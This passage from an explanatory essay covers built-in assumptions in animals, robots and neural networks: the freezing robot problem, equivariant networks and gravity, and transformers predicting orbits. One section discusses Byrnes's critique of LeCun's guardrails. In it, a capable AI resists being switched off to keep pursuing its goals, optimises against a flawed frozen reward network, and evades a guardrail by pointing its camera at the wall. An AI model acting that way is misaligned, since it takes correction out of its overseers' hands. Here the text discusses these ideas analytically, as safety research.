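Here q_N is the learned value of not pecking, q_G is the learned value of pecking, and v is the average reward. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the innate urge, and μ sets how strongly the pigeon favours the better option. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the result into a probability.

With enough experience, the pigeon learns the correct values, q_N = 1 and q_G = 0. It gets food only when it holds back, so v equals p, and the formula becomes

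p = σ(μ(1 − ω − ωp)).

With μ = 5, a pigeon without the urge holds back 99 per cent of the time. This falls to 95 per cent if ω is 0.2 and to 38 per cent if ω is 0.8. If ω is 2/3, the pigeon holds back exactly half the time, whatever μ is. More training would not help, because the learned values are already right. The urge also grows with v, so the more food the pigeon gets, the harder it becomes to hold back.

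The same urge speeds up learning when pecking is the right response. Pigeons learn to peck a lit key faster when food always follows the light than when experimenters reward only the pecks. Dayan and colleagues expect ω to be fairly high in nature because these responses have undergone natural selection for a very long time.

An engineer could build this form of avoidance into a robot. Suppose that approaching a patient to hand over medicine is worth 1, staying away is worth 0, and the built-in pull away from people always has strength 1. With μ = 5, the robot approaches with probability σ(5(1 − 2ω)). That probability is 95 per cent when ω = 0.2 but only 5 per cent when ω = 0.8, even though the robot has learned that it should approach.

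Dayan and colleagues suggest that a separate control process could lower ω when the innate response does harm, or that an animal could infer ω from how reliable each system has been. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) treats the related problem in people as a balance between safety and efficiency.

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested how well young chicks can stop themselves from approaching food. He put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a familiar food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick. For half of them, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did. If a chick walked 10 centimetres towards the cup, the cup moved 20 centimetres away and the gap grew by 10. To reach the food, the chick had to walk away from it and let the cup catch up. For the other half,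 the cup moved half as far as the chick did, so the chick could reach it by walking towards it, but had to walk further than usual.

Each chick had 100 one-minute trials over ten days. The chicks that had to walk away from the cup succeeded in 22 per cent of trials if their whole visible surroundings moved with it, and in 35 per cent if only the cup moved. The other chicks succeeded in 94 and 99 per cent respectively. When Hershberger then kept the cup still, all groups succeeded in at least 96 per cent of trials, so the chicks were neither too weak nor too frightened to reach it.

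Some of the chicks learned but then got worse. In the trials where only the cup moved, they first learned to walk to a piece of shiny tape that marked the right place. With practice, they began to turn towards the food too early and chased it away again. One of the most successful chicks moved sideways with its head up, apparently looking at the wall above the cup, and failed in only six of its last 60 trials. But whenever it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup like the others. After the cup had hit it several times, another chick became afraid and tried to flee, but each step away brought the cup closer.

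Dayan and colleagues attribute the chicks' failure to an innate response overpowering a learned one. Hershberger thought instead that a chick controls what it sees rather than its muscles. It picks something to approach, and its legs automatically move to make that thing look bigger. When the effect of its steps is reversed, each correction increases the error, as it would for a driver whose steering wheel suddenly worked backwards. This explanation doesn't require two competing systems. In a robot, lowering ω would fix a competition between systems, but a reversed control loop needs its sign changed.

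### The freezing robot

A robot can stop in a crowd even if its beliefs are accurate and it is not overly cautious around people. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements, which can be dangerous. Trautman's doctoral thesis describes a run in which the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

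According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly all robots in studies before 2010 first predicted where each person would go and then looked for a path through the remaining space.

Suppose three people walk side by side towards the hospital robot in a corridor 4 metres wide. The robot predicts a band of likely positions for each person. The band widens with time because the person may drift to either side, and it is 0.6 + 0.6t metres wide at t seconds ahead. The three widths add up to 1.8 + 1.8t metres, which reaches 4 metres at t = 2.2/1.8, or about 1.2 seconds. If the bands lie next to each other, they cover the whole corridor from then on, and every path forward seems to risk a collision.

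Even predicting the three people's paths perfectly may not let the robot through. Each band then stays 0.6 metres wide, which leaves 2.2 metres of free space. If the people are evenly spaced, that space is split into four gaps of 0.55 metres, each too narrow for a robot 0.6 metres wide. A rule to keep a metre away from everyone would make it much harder to get through, since the robot would need a gap of 2.6 metres between two people.

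Trautman makes this argument in general form. He gives each robot path a penalty based on its length and any collisions. Even if the robot knows everyone else's path perfectly, it must fit through the space those paths leave free. As more people enter a room of fixed size, less space remains, and the penalty for even the best path rises. Uncertainty can only add to this penalty, because it spreads each person's possible positions over a larger area. Better prediction therefore cannot prevent freezing in a dense crowd, although it helps in a sparse one.

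"Perfect" here means that the robot knows where people will walk but assumes they will walk there whatever it does. But real people make room. If one person in the corridor shifts by 10 centimetres, a gap of 65 centimetres opens and the robot can get through. People cross crowded rooms by adjusting to each other in this way.

To take account of this, Trautman recommends treating the robot as one more member of the crowd. The planner considers combinations of paths, one for each person and one for the robot, and gives a higher probability to those in which everyone avoids everyone else. It picks the most probable combination, and the robot follows its own path from it. The robot could also predict how people will respond to each path it might take, and assume that they will give way. Trautman rejects this approach because such a robot would act as if it controlled the crowd, and would be aggressive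 and possibly dangerous.

The expectation that people will cooperate is also a built-in assumption, but a soft one that the robot can revise. Suppose the robot starts 90 per cent sure that an approaching visitor will make room, and that someone who won't is four times as likely as someone who will to keep walking straight for the next half second. If the visitor keeps straight, the odds of cooperation fall from 9:1 to 9:4, and after another half second to 9:16, or 36 per cent. The robot can then plan a way around. It has to start watching from far enough away, because a robot moving at 1 metre per second and a visitor walking at 1.4 come 2.4 metres closer in that second. A patient with poor eyesight may give it no useful signal until late.

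Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the idea with a real robot that had to cross a cafeteria at lunchtime. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot could not get through without a collision. Without a model of cooperation, 63 per cent of 126 runs were unsafe. When the team added cooperation to the same planner, 19 per cent of 108 runs were unsafe. Trautman and Patel reproduce these results in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*.

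The difference is partly due to the crowds. The planner without cooperation had 58 runs in the four densest bands, while the cooperative planner had only 21. If the cooperative planner had faced the same mix of crowds and failed at its observed rate in each band, its share of unsafe runs would have risen from 19 to about 32 per cent. Cooperation would then roughly halve the failures instead of cutting them by two thirds. This is still a large effect, but the estimate relies on very few runs in the densest crowds. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where people stand nearly shoulder to shoulder, every planner usually failed. A simpler planner that only reacted to its immediate surroundings already failed above 0.55.

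Modelling cooperation requires a lot of computation. If each can move in eight directions at every step, three people and a robot have 8^20, or more than 10^18, possible joint futures over five steps. Programs can examine only a tiny sample of these. Trautman and Patel also acknowledge that their model treats passing on the left and on the right as equally acceptable, although people usually prefer one side.

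Learning from experience doesn't automatically solve the problem either. Trautman and Patel ran two planners trained by deep reinforcement learning in simulation. One still froze, and the other kept moving but collided too often to be safe in a real crowd.

### LeCun's guardrails and Byrnes's objections

Some researchers hope that fixed cost terms can keep far more capable systems safe. The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed this in a 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*. His system would use a learned model of the world to predict the result of each possible sequence of actions, then carry out the sequence with the lowest total cost. A task objective measures how far the result is from the goal. The designers also add guardrail objectives, which LeCun calls "immutable".

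The guardrails apply to every predicted state, not just the last one, so a delivery robot could not make up for driving through a group of visitors by stopping in a safe place afterwards. For long tasks, the system plans at several levels, from "get to the airport" down to single movements, with guardrails at each level. LeCun says guardrails can make such systems "safe by construction". He contrasts this with today's language models, which developers try to make safe through additional training.

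Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, had criticised an earlier version of the design, in which the unchangeable part also contained drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes argues that almost any drive gives a capable system a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot satisfy the drive once it is off. Designers might add a concern for people, but the system would then have conflicting motives, and nothing in the proposal ensures that this concern would outweigh the others. In the terms of the pigeon model, nobody has worked out what ω should be. Byrnes says that removing the listed drives would not be enough, because a system may need curiosity to learn, and even a harmless goal such as designing a better solar cell gives it a reason to stay switched on.

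Byrnes's main objection is that nobody knows what to write into the guardrail. LeCun's earlier version mentioned joy in nearby people as something the system should seek. Byrnes imagines that engineers would ask people to rate video clips, train a network to reproduce the ratings, and freeze it. But the frozen network might give its highest rating to a film of happy people, or to patients on a heroin drip who keep thanking the machine.

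Planning makes such mistakes more likely to matter, because the system searches for the plan with the best score. Suppose the frozen network gives a badly wrong score to only one plan in a million. If the system compares ten plans, the chance that it encounters one of these errors is one in 100,000. If it compares ten million, it will encounter about ten, and a harmful plan that the network wrongly scores as excellent will rank at the top. Freezing the network prevents the system from tampering with it, but also preserves its errors.

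Some readers replied that the guardrail would receive the system's internal description of the world instead of raw video, so a film of happy people might not fool it. But that description changes as the system learns. If a number stands for "person nearby" today and something else next month, a frozen guardrail will keep applying the old meaning. One reader suggested letting the world model change so slowly that engineers can keep the guardrail up to date. "Immutable" would then mean only that engineers, not the training process, change the guardrail. Another reader pointed out that a system can get around an unchangeable cost by controlling what it perceives. For example, a robot whose guardrail counts only the people in view could lower its cost by turning its camera to the wall.

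Others proposed better objectives, such as a prediction of what well-informed people would think of the outcome. Byrnes agreed that the design is easy to improve, but he thinks even an improved version would be far from giving a strong reason to expect safety.

LeCun's lecture does not answer Byrnes directly. LeCun expects engineers to find good guardrails by trial and error in closed test environments, and he compares this to making laws. He also says that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, but Byrnes's argument does not depend on such a desire, because a machine that only wants to design solar cells still has a reason to avoid being switched off. The comparison with laws works better for guardrails that engineers can revise, since legislators regularly close loopholes after someone has used them. LeCun's list of unsolved problems includes planning with inaccurate world models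 and preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain.

"Stay a metre away from people" is much easier to specify than "make people happy", and engineers can check it by measuring the distance. For a robot that can only drive and stop, the worst outcomes are probably failing to detect someone or a long wait. But a more capable robot with the same rule could also find that locking the doors of a hospital ward minimises the time it spends near people.

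## How physical assumptions interact

The hospital robot has its assumptions about space and its assumption about falling at the same time. Their benefits can add up, cancel out, or appear only when the assumptions are combined, so testing each one alone may not show their joint effect. Rules of action, such as keeping away from people, can interact in the same ways, but physical assumptions are easier to study because engineers can compare each forecast with what actually happens.

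### Measuring an interaction

Suppose the engineers build four versions of the robot and let each try to catch 100 falling cups. These are the numbers of cups they miss:

| | Flat map | Three-dimensional map |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption about falling | 50 | 40 |
| "Things fall" built in | 50 | 10 |

With a flat map, the assumption about falling makes no difference, because the map has no heights for a cup to fall through. The three-dimensional map alone saves 10 cups. If the two effects simply added up, the robot with both assumptions would miss 40 cups, but it misses only 10. The difference is the interaction. If E is the number of misses, then

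interaction = E(both) − E(first only) − E(second only) + E(neither),

which here is 10 − 40 − 50 + 50 = −30. An interaction of zero means that the effects add up. Since E counts failures, a negative value means that the assumptions work better together than their separate effects predict, and a positive value means that they work worse. The result is the same if the engineers start with the complete robot and take assumptions away, because this only swaps "both" with "neither" and "first only" with "second only".

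In this example, one assumption depends on the other, because a robot that cannot represent height cannot use the assumption that things fall. Two assumptions can also contradict each other. For instance, no model can satisfy both the assumption that all directions are alike and the assumption that things fall downwards.

Engineers can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose half of all cups near a table's edge fall, but 90 per cent of those that lean over it do. One engineer builds in the assumption that leaning multiplies the odds of a fall by 9, and another builds in the assumption that having the cup's centre past the edge does so. If a cup leans exactly when its centre is past the edge, both assumptions describe the same fact. For a leaning cup, either assumption alone raises the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, which gives the correct forecast of 90 per cent. Together they raise the odds to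 81:1, or 98.8 per cent. The forecast is off by 40 percentage points with neither assumption, 0 with either one and 8.8 with both. The interaction is the error with both, minus the error with each alone, plus the error with neither, or 8.8 − 0 − 0 + 40 = 48.8 percentage points.

The formula does not always detect double counting. Suppose the robot starts with the belief Beta(1, 1), and an engineer adds a record of 98 falling objects, which makes it Beta(99, 1). A colleague then adds a copy of the same record, which makes it Beta(197, 1). On the space station, the robot must see 1 floating cup before it expects fewer than half to fall if it has no record, 99 if it has either copy, and 197 if it has both. The interaction is 197 − 99 − 99 + 1 = 0. A second record of 98 new falls would have had the same effect, so no test of the robot's behaviour can reveal the mistake, and somebody has to check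 where the records came from.

### One set of times, two opposite answers

The video-game study by Dubey and colleagues contains the four numbers that the formula needs. Players took 1.8 minutes on average to finish the original game, 7.7 minutes with meanings and objects hidden, 7.6 minutes with affordances and similarity hidden, and 20 minutes with all of these hidden. The interaction is

20 − 7.7 − 7.6 + 1.8 = 6.5 minutes.

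Hiding everything therefore slowed players by 6.5 minutes more than the two separate slowdowns combined. Each pair of assumptions may partly make up for the loss of the other, so that players struggle badly only when they lose both.

But one can also compare ratios. Hiding the first pair made the game 4.3 times as long, and hiding the second made it 4.2 times as long. If the two effects multiplied, the game with everything hidden would take 7.7 × 7.6 / 1.8, or about 32 minutes. It took 20, so on this scale the combined loss was smaller than expected. The conclusion about deaths also reverses with the choice of scale. Players died 40 times on average with everything hidden, more than the 32 expected if the effects added but far fewer than the 91 expected if they multiplied.

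The appropriate scale depends on how the difficulties combine. If players first work out which blocks are solid and then search for the key, the delays add up. If they have to try four guesses about the key for each of four guesses about the solid blocks, there are 16 combinations, and the delays multiply. The averages alone cannot show which happened.

Both answers were also partly determined by the limits on how long players could take. Starting from the 20-minute game, restoring one pair of assumptions saved 12.4 minutes and restoring the other saved 12.3. If these savings had added up, players would have finished the original game in minus 4.7 minutes, so the additive interaction had to be positive. On the ratio scale, the interaction had to be negative, because an average of 32 minutes would have been needed for no interaction and players had at most 30.

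The players who gave up make the ratio result even less certain. If 31 per cent of those who started the hardest version would have needed an hour, and the rest averaged 20 minutes, the true average would be about 32 minutes, and the interaction on the ratio scale would disappear. Higher pay may also have changed who took part and how long they kept trying.

If an assumption improves performance on its own but worsens it when another assumption is present, the two interact whatever scale is used to measure performance. Changing the scale cannot turn the harm into a benefit as long as larger values stay larger. The two descriptions of the leaning cup interact in this way, since adding the second to the first makes a correct forecast wrong.

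### Why a fully symmetric model cannot predict falling

The clash between "all directions are alike" and "things fall" is even more severe, and one can prove it in a few lines. Let f be a model that receives the position x and velocity v of a single particle and predicts its acceleration. If the model treats all positions alike, then

f(x + t, v) = f(x, v)

for every shift t. The position therefore makes no difference, and we can write f(v). If the model also treats all directions alike, it is equivariant to rotations, so

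f(Rv) = R f(v)

for every rotation R. Now suppose the particle is at rest, so that v = 0. Rotating a velocity of zero changes nothing, so f(0) = R f(0) for every R. The predicted acceleration must therefore be an arrow that no rotation can change.

This arrow has components (a, b, c), where c is the vertical part. A half turn about the vertical axis changes it to (−a, −b, c), so a and b must be zero. A half turn about a horizontal axis reverses c, so c must be zero too. The model therefore has to predict that a cup released from the gripper will stay in the air, when it actually accelerates at 9.8 metres per second every second. Training cannot change this prediction, because the symmetry is a hard assumption.

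Tests with moving objects can hide the fault. A rotation about the direction of travel leaves the velocity unchanged, so it must leave the predicted acceleration unchanged too, which means the acceleration can only point forwards or backwards along the path. The model could learn from falling cups to add 9.8 metres per second every second in the direction of motion, and it would predict their fall correctly. But it would also predict that a cup tossed upwards speeds up towards the ceiling, and that a cup thrown sideways never curves down.

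Unlike a point, a real cup has a shape that can supply a direction. The model could learn from upright cups that a cup accelerates towards its own base. It would then predict that an upside-down cup rises.

*Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (Xie and Smidt, 2024) gives the general rule that the output of an equivariant function must have at least as much symmetry as its input. If a rotation g leaves the input x unchanged, then g f(x) = f(gx) = f(x), so g also leaves the output unchanged. *Finding Symmetry Breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks* (2020) connects this rule to the physicist Pierre Curie's principle that any asymmetry in an effect must already be present in its causes. For example, a particle at rest has no direction of motion, so it can't accelerate in a particular direction unless something else supplies one.

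In Wang and colleagues' terms, the symmetry here is incorrect, not just extrinsic. Rotating a particle at rest leaves it unchanged, so the rotated input occurs every time a cup is released.

### Giving the network an arrow for gravity

Engineers can repair the model by supplying the direction of gravity, g, as a second input vector. The symmetry condition becomes f(Rv, Rg) = R f(v, g). For a particle at rest, the only rotations that leave the input unchanged are now those about the vertical axis. These rotations also leave a vertical acceleration unchanged, so the model can predict that the particle will fall.

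A second repair is to require symmetry only for rotations about the vertical. If **g** always points the same way, the two repairs allow the same forecasts. They differ when the robot drives up a ramp and its sensors tilt by 5 degrees. A model with a fixed vertical axis would predict that a cup dropped from one metre lands about 9 centimetres to the side of where it actually lands. A model that receives **g** from a tilt sensor would avoid this error. On the space station, engineers could set **g** to zero, and the same model would correctly predict that a released cup floats.

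Han, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Physical Dynamics with Subequivariant Graph Neural Networks*, named this reduced symmetry subequivariance. Their network computes a forecast in three steps:

1. It collects the relevant arrows, such as velocities and the distances between particles, and adds **g**.
2. It calculates the lengths of the arrows and the angles between them, which stay the same when everything turns together.
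3. An ordinary network turns these numbers into weights, and the forecast is the weighted sum of the arrows.

For a single particle, the forecast is α**v** + β**g**, where α and β can depend on the particle's speed and the angle between its motion and the vertical. Setting α = 0 and β = 1 gives free fall, and a negative α adds air resistance. Without **g**, the forecast is α**v**, which is zero for a particle at rest, as the proof requires. Han and colleagues also proved that a network of this form can approximate any function with the reduced symmetry as closely as desired.

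The team tested the subequivariant network on eight kinds of simulated scene, including falling dominoes and colliding objects, with thousands of particles in a typical scene. The network had to predict whether two marked objects would touch. In the original domino scenes, the dominoes always fell from left to right. An earlier network without rotational symmetry was right 78.6 per cent of the time on these scenes, but only 53.3 per cent of the time when the team rotated the test scenes about the vertical axis. Training it on rotated scenes raised this to 74.7 per cent. The subequivariant network reached 89.1 per cent however the scenes were rotated, and it had the highest accuracy in seven of the eight kinds of scene.

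To isolate the clash, the team gave the same network full rotational symmetry and no arrow for the direction of gravity. Its accuracy dropped from 89.1 to 79.6 per cent on dominoes, from 78.1 to 65.3 per cent on scenes with containers and from 74.1 to 68.1 per cent on dropped objects. The network cannot represent falling, but the surfaces of floors and tables in the scenes supply a direction, which helps explain why the drops were not larger. If the table is always level, "towards the table top" works nearly as well as "down".

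This substitute fails when the table tilts, because a fully symmetric network must make the same forecast for the tilted scene as for the level one, only tilted. If it predicts that dominoes stand still on a level table, it cannot predict that they slide down a slope. Han and colleagues tilted a row of dominoes while keeping gravity pointing straight down, and their network predicted that the lowest domino would slide. They report this as an illustration and did not measure how often such forecasts were right.

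The gravity arrow explains only part of the network's success. Adding a similar arrow to two earlier, fully symmetric networks raised their average accuracy over the eight kinds of scene by about 3 and 2 percentage points, but slightly lowered it for some kinds. Removing the information about which particles belong to the same object harmed the new network nearly as much as restoring full symmetry did. Another network, symmetric only in the horizontal plane, was right about just 59.1 per cent of the domino scenes. The team did not test its network with a gravity arrow but no symmetry, so one of the four results needed to calculate the interaction is missing.

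The assumption made learning more efficient. In simulations of cubes falling under gravity of varying strength, the new network trained on 200 examples and then predicted positions 40 steps ahead about as accurately as two networks without rotational symmetry did after training on 5,000.

Since these 2022 results, researchers have applied the idea to systems that act. *Subequivariant Graph Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments* (2023) describes simulated creatures that start facing a random direction and have to reach a random destination. Their networks receive one arrow for gravity and another for the target. A creature that learns to walk north can therefore also walk east, but its network doesn't have to treat walking on the floor like walking up a wall.

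### When the missing direction is a matter of chance

Giving a rotation-equivariant network the direction of gravity doesn't let it predict which way a pencil balanced on its tip will fall. Rotating the pencil and the direction of gravity about the vertical leaves both unchanged, so the network's prediction must also stay the same under that rotation. The network therefore has to predict that the pencil stays upright, although a real pencil would fall.

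Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking: the laws favour no direction, but each individual outcome has one. Xie and Smidt contrast it with explicit symmetry breaking, in which something in the surroundings, such as gravity or a magnetic field, singles out a direction. They illustrate the spontaneous case with the energy curve

U(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + 1.

The function U(x) has two lowest points, at x = 1 and x = −1, and is symmetric about zero. A network with this mirror symmetry cannot output one rather than the other, so it outputs their average, x = 0. But U(0) = 1 is the highest value between the two points, so the network's answer is worse than any other nearby.

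Xie and Smidt have the program draw a direction at random from a suitable set and give it to the network as an additional input. A fixed direction would be wrong here, because a pencil can fall in any direction. With a random one, each forecast has a direction, while the full set of possible forecasts remains symmetric. The method assumes that the program can detect the symmetries of the input and the desired output.

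For explicit symmetry breaking, the 2020 paper gives a way to find what is missing. The network receives an additional input, and the program calculates which change to this input would reduce the error fastest. Suppose, as the simplest case, that the input is an arrow w that the network adds to its predicted acceleration. For cups at rest, the squared error is |w − **g**|². Starting from w = 0, the error falls fastest if w moves towards **g**, which points straight down. The engineers would learn that the network needs a gravity arrow even if they had not thought of gravity.

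An equivariant network can also lose more information than symmetry requires, which *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) calls symmetry increase. Suppose a network describes each floor tile by a single arrow in the plane of the floor. A square tile looks the same after a quarter turn, so its arrow must also stay the same after that turn, and only an arrow of length zero does. The network then cannot tell whether the tile has been turned by 45 degrees, although that turn visibly changes it. The paper proves that one can calculate the smallest possible loss from the type of description the network uses, and that most equivariant networks lose no more than this minimum. Engineers can therefore check in advance whether a description is rich enough.

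### When the symmetry fails in only a few places

Gravity breaks the symmetry in the same way everywhere, so a single arrow showing its direction can restore it. Other exceptions are local, such as a bed in the middle of a ward. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) shows how a local exception can affect a robot's behaviour elsewhere.

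Suppose the robot's network receives only the positions of the robot and its goal, and treats the ward as the same after each quarter turn. A bed blocks one square, but the three squares that match it under quarter turns are free. The network must make the same forecast for all four, so it predicts the average, a quarter of attempts to enter failing, which is wrong for every square.

The error then spreads through the robot's planning. In reinforcement learning, the value of a square is the discounted reward the robot can expect from there, and the program calculates it from the values of the squares the robot can reach next. With a discount factor of 0.9, an overestimate of 1 point at one square can add 0.9 points to the value of the square before it, 0.81 to the one before that, and 0.35 to a square ten steps away. The robot may therefore choose a poor route even in a part of the ward where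 the symmetry assumption is correct.

Chang and colleagues prove an upper limit on this effect. If δ is the largest error in a single step of the calculation, no value can be wrong by more than δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This limit can be far too high to be useful. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, their formula gives δ = 13.5 for the blocked square, and so a maximum error of 135. But all values in such a problem lie between −10 and 10, so no error can exceed 20. The proof shows that errors can spread, but experiments are needed to find out how much damage they do.

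To fix this, the team trains two forecasting networks, one symmetric and one ordinary. The robot chooses its action with an ordinary network where the two forecasts differ by an unusually large amount, and with a symmetric one everywhere else. In a simulated grid, strictly symmetric agents got much worse as the team added obstacles, while agents that could switch continued to do well. Without obstacles, the switching agents behaved like purely symmetric ones.

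Results for simulated bodies were more mixed. Switching gave the best results for a four-legged walker and for a robot arm that had to reach a given position and orientation. On the arm task, strictly symmetric agents became unstable or failed completely. But they earned the highest final reward on a swimming robot whose symmetry was nearly exact. An ordinary agent ended slightly ahead on a one-legged hopper.

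Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method helps little where the symmetry fails everywhere, and give gravity as the example. The program would then use the ordinary network nearly all the time and learn hardly faster than it would with no built-in symmetry. For gravity, it is better to build in only the smaller symmetry about the vertical axis.

In the grid, adding the obstacles to the input might also have helped, because the agents received no information about them. If the bed's position were part of the input, turning the ward would turn the bed as well, and the symmetry would hold again. Switching is more useful for exceptions that nobody knows about in advance.

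### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Gravity also governs the planets, where researchers have tested whether a network can discover the law behind the motion by itself. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a force

F = G · m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law also applies to falling cups.

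Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position of each planet in a solar system. The transformer had about 109 million weights, and its training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets did not move.

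The team then trained it further to output the force on a planet. For our solar system, they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces and had the network predict the rest. If the network had already based its forecasts on Newton's law, these few examples should have been enough, but its force predictions were poor. In a larger test, the team used a program that searches for a formula to fit a network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five did not contain the distance r. When the team gave a simple method the true positions, speeds and masses, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

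The strange formulas differ from one another, which shows that the network's errors followed no single law. They aren't evidence that the network had learned five laws of gravity, because a search program will find some formula for almost any set of numbers, including badly wrong ones.

A planet's orbit around a much heavier sun reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, which affects the force, so the test could seem unfair. Vafa and colleagues addressed this by revealing the force at two moments of each test orbit, so that only the effect of distance remained to be worked out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and again got a nonsensical law.

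Results from the board game Othello suggest why accurate prediction was not enough. The team trained several types of network to predict moves, and the networks' top choices were nearly always legal. But on new tasks, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Predicting the next move had required only information about which moves were legal. A network that predicts orbits may likewise learn anything that is enough to predict the next position, and the force law is only one possibility.

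Vafa and colleagues also gave three commercial language models from 2025 a few force values and asked them to fill in the rest. Most answers were poor. This is weaker evidence, because the test covered only five solar systems, the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, and newer models have since replaced all three.

### Assumptions that work only together

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the failure on missing assumptions. The first is that nearby points are similar. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, a unit like a word in a language model. Random numbers represent each token at first, so bin 3,500 starts out no more similar to bin 3,501 than to bin 1. The network has to learn from data which bins are neighbours.

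The network learned only roughly which positions its tokens represented. When Liu and colleagues tried to predict the true coordinates from the trained network's tokens, the R² was 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network can hardly use a law that depends on distance if it can't measure distances accurately.

With fewer bins, it is easier to learn which bins are neighbours. In experiments with a simpler back-and-forth motion, the remaining error 1 − R² was roughly proportional to V^1.33 / D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. But using fewer bins also makes each one wider, and very wide bins make the forecasts imprecise.

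Using coordinates instead of tokens as input avoids this problem because nearness is then built in. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked worse, which Liu and colleagues traced to accumulating errors. To predict many steps ahead, the network has to use each forecast as input for the next one. If every step enlarges an error by 10 per cent, an error of 0.001 grows to 0.117 after 50 steps. In the experiments, simulated planets often crashed into the sun or flew away. Tokens limit such errors because a forecast that is slightly off usually still falls into the right bin.

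The remedy was to add random noise to the past positions during training while leaving the correct answer unchanged, so the network learned to make good forecasts from slightly wrong inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than tokens at every amount of training data, whereas without noise they could do worse than the best tokens when data was plentiful.

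Building in nearness therefore helped only when combined with a second assumption, that small errors in the past should not change the future much. An engineer who tested continuous coordinates without the second assumption would have rejected them, as Vafa and colleagues did. Liu and colleagues varied the noise for continuous coordinates and the number of bins for tokens, but they did not test a network with both tokens and noise, so the size of the interaction cannot be calculated.

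### Two past positions or a hundred

Even with continuous coordinates and noise, the network did not clearly represent forces. This required one more assumption, that the next position depends only on the very recent past. Newton's law has this property. If a planet's last two positions are r_prev and r_now, and Δt is the time between them, then

r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_prev + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration due to the sun's gravity. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun.

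Suppose a planet circles the sun at distance 1, in units where its speed and acceleration are also 1. With Δt = 0.2, it moves from (0.9801, −0.1987) to (1, 0) in one step. Over the next step, a straight line would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). The sun's pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987), so two past positions and the force give an almost perfect forecast.

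A network with access to more past positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve without calculating any force. Three exact positions are enough, because an ellipse with the sun at a known focus has three unknowns.

Liu and colleagues changed the network's context, the number of past positions it receives, and then checked which quantities they could read off its internal activity as weighted sums:

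| Context | Forces (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the network with the short context Newtonian and the one with the long context Keplerian. The Keplerian network was better at predicting far ahead, which they attribute to its greater resistance to noise. The formula above supports this explanation. If each past position has an independent random error of 1 centimetre, continuing the straight line gives an error of about 2.2 centimetres, since √(2² + 1²) = √5. A curve fitted to 100 positions averages out most of these errors.

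The short context helps engineers find forces in the network but harms long-range forecasts. The same pair of assumptions can therefore interact positively on one measure and negatively on another, even if the scale stays the same.

The evidence that the network uses Newton's law is also weaker than the R² of 0.999 suggests. Rearranging the formula gives a = (r_next − 2r_now + r_prev)/(Δt)², so the acceleration is a weighted sum of three positions. If the network's activity contains its two inputs and an accurate forecast, both components of the force can be read from that activity even if the network never calculated them. The strength of the force is not a weighted sum of positions, so the high score for it is better evidence.

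Vafa and colleagues had already warned that this way of reading a network shows what information the network contains but not whether it uses that information. Their own test, which checks how the network answers new questions, is more demanding. Liu and colleagues' task was also easier, because every planet in their data circled a sun of the same mass. The force therefore depended only on position, and the network did not have to learn how mass affects it.

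Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would perform better in situations unlike those in its training. Suppose something strikes a planet and knocks it onto a new orbit. Two steps later, a network with a context of 2 receives only positions from the new orbit. A network with a context of 100 will receive some positions from the old ellipse for nearly 100 steps, and if it was trained only on undisturbed orbits, its training won't have taught it to ignore them. Similarly, if a cup bounced off a bed rail in mid-air, a long record of its earlier path would make the hospital robot's forecast worse.

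## What happens when avoidance meets goals and other rules

Avoidance rules can also fail in combination. Suppose the hospital robot starts at (8, 0.5) and has to reach a goal at (0, 0), with distances in metres. One person stands at (3, 0.9) and another at (3, −0.9), and the robot's centre must stay at least 1 metre from each. The robot reaches the goal if only one of them is there, but with both it gets stuck about 3.4 metres short, although it has plenty of room to drive round the pair.

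This is a deadlock, in which a system stops short of its goal because its own rules cancel out. It differs from the freezing robot problem, where the planner rates every path as unsafe. Here a safe path exists and the robot's information is accurate, but the robot stops because of how the safety filter combines the goal with the two limits.

### How a safety filter chooses an action

Many engineers build safety filters with control barrier functions. In *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems*, Mestres, Mousavi and Ames (2026) mention cruise control, walking robots and aircraft among the method's uses.

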